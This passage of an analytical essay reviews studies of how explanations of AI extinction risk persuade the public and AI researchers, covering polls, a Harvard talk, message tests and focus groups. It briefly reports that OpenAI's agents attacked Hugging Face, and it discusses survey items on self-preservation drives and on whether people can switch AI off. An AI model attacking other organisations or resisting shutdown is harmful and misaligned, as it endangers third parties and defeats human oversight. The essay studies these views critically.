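| A story about gradually losing control | 1.88 | 2.04 |
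| Experts are worried | 1.52 | 1.56 |
| Superintelligence, explained by comparison with an eight-year-old in charge of a business | 1.36 | 1.60 |
| AI takes goals literally and pursues instrumental goals | 1.24 | 1.60 |

Overall, 79 per cent of people said they had become more concerned. Wilson concluded that people's views of AI risk are quite easy to influence, but his method made that result likely. He asked people to judge their own change of mind, offered them three ways to say "more" and only one to say "less", and had no comparison group. Twenty of the participants were his friends and family. Wilson argues for building a mass movement on AI safety, so he had reason to hope for this result. Differences between the four texts at least as large as these would occur by chance nearly one time in five.

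The instrumental goals explanation scored low, although Wilson had expected it to work. In conversation, he had found it effective with people who said that AI is just a machine and has no desires. He could choose it for those people after hearing their objection, but the study gave it to people at random, and it may do nothing for those who never had that objection.

### An evening at Harvard

The most striking figures about newcomers come from a public event at Harvard University on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then put questions and counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions at the end. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, compared the answers of 89 people who completed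 a survey both before and after:

| Familiarity with the arguments beforehand | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

One other person had heard nothing about the arguments before. All the groups started with similar estimates, so a lower starting point does not explain why the newcomers' estimates moved further.

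The 60 per cent figure represents nine of 15 people. With so few, the true share for an audience like this one could be anywhere from about 32 to 84 per cent. The apparent reversal among experts depends on two people, and Kestin and Soares call the evidence for it weak. They also report that the median estimate for the whole audience rose from 50 to 70 per cent. This exaggerates the change, because people chose from bands such as 40 to 60 per cent and the median could only jump from the middle of one band to the middle of the next. The average rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent.

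There was no control group. People who had just listened to Soares for an hour may have given higher answers because they knew what he thought, although the survey was anonymous. Another 40 people answered the first survey but not the second. If people who disliked the talk were more likely to leave or ignore the second survey, the figures overstate the talk's effect. Both people on stage wrote the paper, and one of them was measuring the success of his own talk. Nobody surveyed the audience again a month later to see whether the effect lasted.

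These newcomers were not typical either. Their median estimate before the talk was ten times the 5 per cent that AI researchers gave in 2023, though Kestin and Soares had told them to assume that companies would proceed "largely unimpeded". People who choose to spend an evening on a book with that title are probably more open to its argument than most. The study shows that such people can become more worried after a good explanation, but it doesn't show that newcomers in general do.

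Newcomers' confidence in their answers also rose the most, by 0.8 on a five-point scale. Kestin and Soares take the link between higher estimates and higher confidence as a sign that people really changed their beliefs. They may be right, but listening to an able speaker for an hour can make people confident whether or not the speaker is correct.

The evening may qualify the AI Impacts result on counterarguments. Kestin raised objections in front of the audience, including that language models may be easier to give good goals because they learn from human writing, and people still moved up overall. The results may differ because Soares could answer Kestin, while nobody answered the printed counterarguments. No study has compared answered and unanswered objections.

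### Longer explanations and human-like wording

If people are unworried because they have heard too little, a fuller explanation should worry them more. In *Study Report*, Travis M. describes a fair test of this by the research organisation Clearer Thinking. In October 2025 it asked 403 Americans, recruited through its own platform, to rate 16 concerns about AI from 0 to 4. It randomly assigned 200 of them to read a one-sentence definition of each concern, and the other 203 to read the definition and a longer description with examples.

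The longer descriptions raised average concern by only 0.14, which was not statistically significant. This is better evidence than Wilson's because there was a comparison group and people did not have to judge whether they had changed. But the figure is an average over all 16 concerns, from extinction to students cheating on homework. The effect could have been larger for superintelligence, where the longer text explained that a system told to make money would have a reason to stop anyone interfering. People who said they knew more about AI were no more or less concerned than others, although the sample included too few experts to say much about them.

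Superintelligence came 13th of the 16 concerns, though the average person was still more than "somewhat concerned" about it. Misinformation, scams and the use of AI by authoritarian governments came top, followed by the loss of jobs. Armed drones that choose their own targets came sixth, and the gradual transfer of decisions to AI came seventh. Concerns ranked next to each other were often too close to separate, but the top three were clearly ahead of the bottom 12.

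A common complaint about warnings of AI catastrophe is that they frighten people by describing programs as if they were human. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether such wording changes people's views. They edited published articles about language models and recommendation systems into two versions. In one version, for example, nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while in the other, nobody fully understands the mechanisms behind them. The 718 participants each read one version, then answered questions about who is responsible for harm, whether humans could lose control, and similar matters.

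The wording made little or no difference. For all but one of the questions, the combined results favoured the hypothesis that the two versions have the same effect on people, and they were inconclusive on the other. This counts only partly against the complaint. The articles were neutral explanations, so the experiment did not test whether "the AI wants to survive" is more alarming in a warning than "the AI's actions keep it running". Hou and colleagues also point out that years of exposure to such wording might have an effect that one sitting does not. The US National Science Foundation and South Korea's science ministry supported the work, and neither has an obvious interest in the answer.

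Another 97 people read articles about catastrophic risks, which the researchers called the "Doomsday" condition. Afterwards they took a much less favourable view of AI's effect on society and had less faith in safety testing. The researchers measured the strength of the evidence with Bayes factors, which compare how likely the results would be if people's views had changed with how likely they would be if they had not. The factor was about 147,000 for AI's effect on society and 37 for safety testing. The result was inconclusive on whether humans could lose control of AI, although that question is much closer to what the articles warned about.

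The warnings made people think worse of AI but did not clearly convince them of the danger described. The result for safety testing is weaker than its Bayes factor suggests, because the researchers asked different questions about it before and after the reading, always in the same order. Some of the change could therefore have come from the questions. The result for AI's effect on society is more secure because they asked the same question both times.

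### Messages that make people want to act

Campaigners usually care less about people's estimates than about whether they will write to a politician. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes, and tested them on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Each person answered 15 questions. In each question, they saw four messages and chose which would make them most and least likely to act, for example by signing a petition. Each person saw each message about three times on average.

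Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children and then weapons of mass destruction. Inequality and mental health did worse, and existential risk came last. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth. Messages about children had the most consistent scores, which suggests that their success did not depend on the wording of one message.

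This method forces people to choose, so nobody can call every message excellent. But it only ranks the messages and doesn't measure how many people each one would move to act. Each theme was also represented by only three messages. Mental health scored low largely because of a single message about an AI therapist, and would have scored about average without it.

The test also measured what people said would motivate them, which may differ from what they do. In the researchers' focus groups, people cared a lot about jobs but rarely connected them with politics, because they thought it was up to them to retrain. If that is typical, the winning theme may produce fewer letters to politicians than its score suggests.

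Trippenbach and colleagues say extinction messages fail because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate rapid growth and have no personal experience of such a disaster. They admit they have no direct experimental evidence of this for AI. They also discuss a counterexample, the 1983 television film *The Day After*, which affected public opinion although it portrayed the enormous destruction of a nuclear war. They answer that many viewers remembered the Second World War and everyone knew about Hiroshima. This is plausible, and it implies that a real AI disaster would make such messages more effective.

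The paper does not say who paid for the test. Two of its four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to mobilise the public on AI risks, and another works for the campaign agency Blue State. They wanted to find messages that would help bring about regulation, including regulation to reduce catastrophic risks. They share the campaigners' worry about extinction, so they had little reason to want the extinction messages to fail, which makes the result somewhat more believable. However, the result is about motivation, and a person who ranks extinction last may think it quite likely but doubt that a petition would help.

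### Agreeing with a policy

In July and August 2026 the research firm Engagious played scripts about AI to groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who turned a dial to record their reactions as they listened. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that people in the first round supported six proposed policies whether or not they worried about future catastrophes. The policies included government testing of AI systems, mandatory reporting of dangerous incidents and a way for companies to switch their systems off in a crisis. Conservatives were more willing to accept specific measures like these than "more regulation" in general.

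The first script quoted warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, to make catastrophe seem plausible. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the warnings with an account of how OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of the attack, and many were horrified. According to Engagious, they stopped seeing catastrophe as implausible scaremongering, although the story also reminded them of films such as *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *Terminator*.

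It is hard to know how much of the change the story caused. Engagious gives no group sizes or scores, and it also rewrote other parts of the script. For example, it replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that AI is dehumanising, and it acknowledged that the danger sounded like science fiction. Engagious does not name its client, who was probably sympathetic to regulation, since the summary presents the result as a "compelling narrative in support of safety guardrails". Participants also heard an optimistic script, but Engagious says that many of the script's arguments were weak.

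News of the attack did not have the same effect on its own. In Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, a columnist whose fiancé works at Anthropic wrote soon afterwards that few people seemed prepared to face the attack's implications. This is one writer's impression, but it is compatible with the focus groups, where most participants first heard of the attack from a script that also explained why it mattered.

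Wilson's results give some further support to the idea that views on policy and belief are separate. The text about instrumental goals raised concern the least, yet it increased support for regulation about as much as two of the other texts did. About a quarter of its readers said they were no more concerned, but nearly a third said they were much more supportive of regulation.

### The reasons people give for disagreeing

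Another way to find out what would convince people is to ask those who are unconvinced. In May 2023 hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Researchers later asked 1,101 Americans whether they agreed with it and why. They sorted the explanations of the 342 people who disagreed, some of whom gave more than one reason:

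| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other problems are more important | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| People will control AI | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of it, for example because it has no feelings | 5.0% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |
| AI is not physical | 0.6% |

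Newcomers do ask how software could kill anybody, but only two of the people who disagreed said that AI could not cause harm because it has no physical form. The explanations most often given to beginners, such as the coffee robot and the program that hacks a power station, answer the objections that people will control AI, that it isn't capable of harm and that it isn't physical. Together, those objections came from at most 14 or 15 per cent of the people who disagreed. The most common objection was about priorities, and none of the ten arguments on the AI Impacts list is mainly about priorities.

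The wording of the statement probably led more people to raise that objection, because it prompted them to compare AI with nuclear war. Someone who rejects the comparison might still support measures against AI risk. People also don't always know why they hold an opinion, so answering the reason they give may not change their minds. "AI will not cause extinction" restates the disagreement more than it explains it. Some people who wrote it may have been thinking of AI's lack of a body without saying so.

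Younger people were more likely to say that other problems matter more. Forty-three per cent of those below the median age of 30 gave this reason, compared with 28 per cent of older people. Kestin and Soares cite two other polls on the same statement that fit this pattern. In 2023, 70 per cent of 1,001 American voters agreed with the statement, but only about 40 per cent of 273 Harvard undergraduates did in 2024. However, students at one university may differ from voters in many ways besides age.

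People can also view AI favourably and still be anxious about it. Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026) reports on 1,087 adults who answered open questions aloud in March and April 2026. They used AI and saw its potential, yet concern was widespread. People who raise the "AI has benefits" objection may therefore be worried about AI too.

### Two camps among researchers

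Many AI researchers are new to the argument that AI could kill people. In early 2022, before ChatGPT appeared, Vael Gates interviewed about 100 researchers, presented the standard arguments for extinction risk and asked for their reactions. They preferred material written by and for machine-learning researchers, with more technical detail and less philosophy. This suggests that the paperclip and gorilla examples may be poor introductions for AI researchers, even if other readers like them.

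Field used 42 of those interviews to find the most common objections and turned them into statements for his survey of 111 experts. The answers fell into two camps. The "tool" camp tended to agree that future AI systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch off a system that behaves badly, and that warnings of catastrophe are overstated. The "agent" camp tended to agree that advanced systems will develop drives towards self-preservation and control, and that researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

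The two camps are tendencies that overlap. Across the sample, 37 per cent agreed that future systems will be tools without their own goals, 35 per cent agreed that people can always switch them off, and 51 per cent agreed that self-preservation drives will emerge. But 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so a fair number of people in the tool camp must have agreed too. When Field asked for the biggest misconception about catastrophic risk, two people each named something close to the other camp's view. One gave the belief that AI will eventually destroy humans, and the other gave the belief that people can switch off AI systems that misbehave.

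Field thinks that unfamiliarity explains some of the scepticism. His abstract says that only 21 per cent of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence, but that is actually the share who said they knew the idea "well" or "a fair amount". Another 63 per cent had never heard of it or had only heard of it, which leaves about 16 per cent who knew a little. So at least 37 per cent had heard of it, and probably more, because the 63 per cent includes people who recognised only the name.

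People who knew the term were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23), so familiarity would account for only about 5 per cent of the variation in that opinion. The difference was larger for another term, scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Of those who knew this term well or fairly well, 15 per cent agreed that people can always switch AI off, compared with 41 per cent of the rest.

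These figures can't establish that reading about the subject makes people worry. People who are already worried have more reason to read about it, and most of the survey's few safety researchers came from a fellowship programme that also paid for the study. Knowing a term also differs from accepting the idea. Half of the experts agreed that self-preservation drives will emerge, though most were unfamiliar with the name of the theory that predicts them.

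Field tested this more directly by giving each expert one of four texts at random: an extract by Stuart Russell on AI's goals, Bill Joy's older essay on the dangers of new technology, Leopold Aschenbrenner's dramatic account of the near future, or a magazine article that did not mention extinction. Concern rose slightly, but none of the texts had a statistically significant effect on the experts' opinions. Readers found Russell's extract the most plausible. One expert complained that the assigned text contained "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

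Only 87 people reached that part of the survey, about 22 for each text, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect. Its results still make it unlikely that a single short reading changes many researchers' minds. About 10 per cent of the people Field invited took part, and those with strong views on either side may have been the most willing to reply.

### Where the findings agree and conflict

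The clearest finding across these studies is that extinction is not what most concerns or motivates the American public. Extinction came last in the test of motivation, superintelligence came 13th among the concerns Clearer Thinking measured, and the most common reason for rejecting the 2023 statement was that other problems matter more. The studies used different people and methods, so a fault in one would not explain the whole pattern.

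Newcomers may respond better to stories about people gradually losing control, or about familiar activities going wrong, than to the argument about goals, though agreement on this is weaker. AI Impacts and Wilson both found this preference, but neither had enough participants to rank the arguments reliably. The Harvard talk shows that people can also be persuaded that software could become a dangerous new agent when a skilled speaker has an hour to make the argument.

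The studies conflict on whether warnings from experts are persuasive. Such warnings ranked last in the AI Impacts poll and second of four in Wilson's, and in the focus groups they persuaded liberals but not conservatives. However, the warnings ranged from a statistic about what researchers think to a statement by the head of a company that sells the product, which some listeners might reasonably take for advertising.

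They also seem to conflict on whether explanations change people's minds at all, but much of that conflict follows the design of the studies:

| Study | Comparison group | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wilson | None | 79% said they were more concerned |
| Kestin and Soares | None | 33% raised their estimate, 7% lowered it |
| Hou and colleagues (catastrophe articles) | None in the main analysis | Clearly worse view of AI's effect on society, but no clear change on losing control |
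| AI Impacts | A dummy argument | 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it |
| Travis M. | One-sentence definitions | No significant difference |
| Field | An article that did not mention extinction | No significant difference |

The studies without a comparison group tend to report larger effects, perhaps because some participants gave the answer they thought the researchers wanted. But warnings can have a real effect, as catastrophic headlines did in the much larger experiments on distraction, which had comparison groups. Short explanations usually seem to change opinions a little, and longer or live ones may do more. Nobody has shown how long any of these changes last.

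### Why persuading people is not evidence

The fact that an argument persuades people is evidence that it is sound only to the extent that sound arguments persuade people more often than unsound ones. Suppose that half of all arguments about AI are sound, and that a typical audience is persuaded by 60 per cent of the sound ones and 50 per cent of the unsound ones. Learning that an argument persuaded such an audience would then raise the probability that it is sound from 50 per cent to about 55 per cent (0.6 / (0.6 + 0.5)).

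The difference may be smaller than that in quick polls. People found a text about music more compelling than most of the arguments about extinction, and printing objections below the same arguments reversed the direction in which people's views shifted. People also gave substantially lower probabilities when they chose from ranges on buttons. None of this changes how dangerous AI is, and the most persuasive set-up in the British experiment on political opinions was also often wrong about the facts.

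An argument can also be right even if it doesn't persuade the public. For example, Wilson's low score for instrumental goals is not evidence about whether real systems resemble the coffee robot. Similarly, the fact that extinction came last in the motivation test doesn't support the sceptics' view.

The story of the attack on Hugging Face is different because it adds evidence as well as drama. A listener who assumed that AI systems never attack anyone unless told to should change his mind. The story is much weaker evidence that a system could kill everyone or that people could not stop it, but a horrified listener may come to believe all three at once.

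Campaigners also test their explanations on audiences and choose among them accordingly, which makes popularity an even poorer guide to whether an explanation is true. Engagious recommends starting with problems people already care about, such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, and then using the credibility gained to talk about catastrophe. A listener who is right to worry about his job may then trust the speaker about extinction too, although the claim that AI will kill people needs its own evidence.
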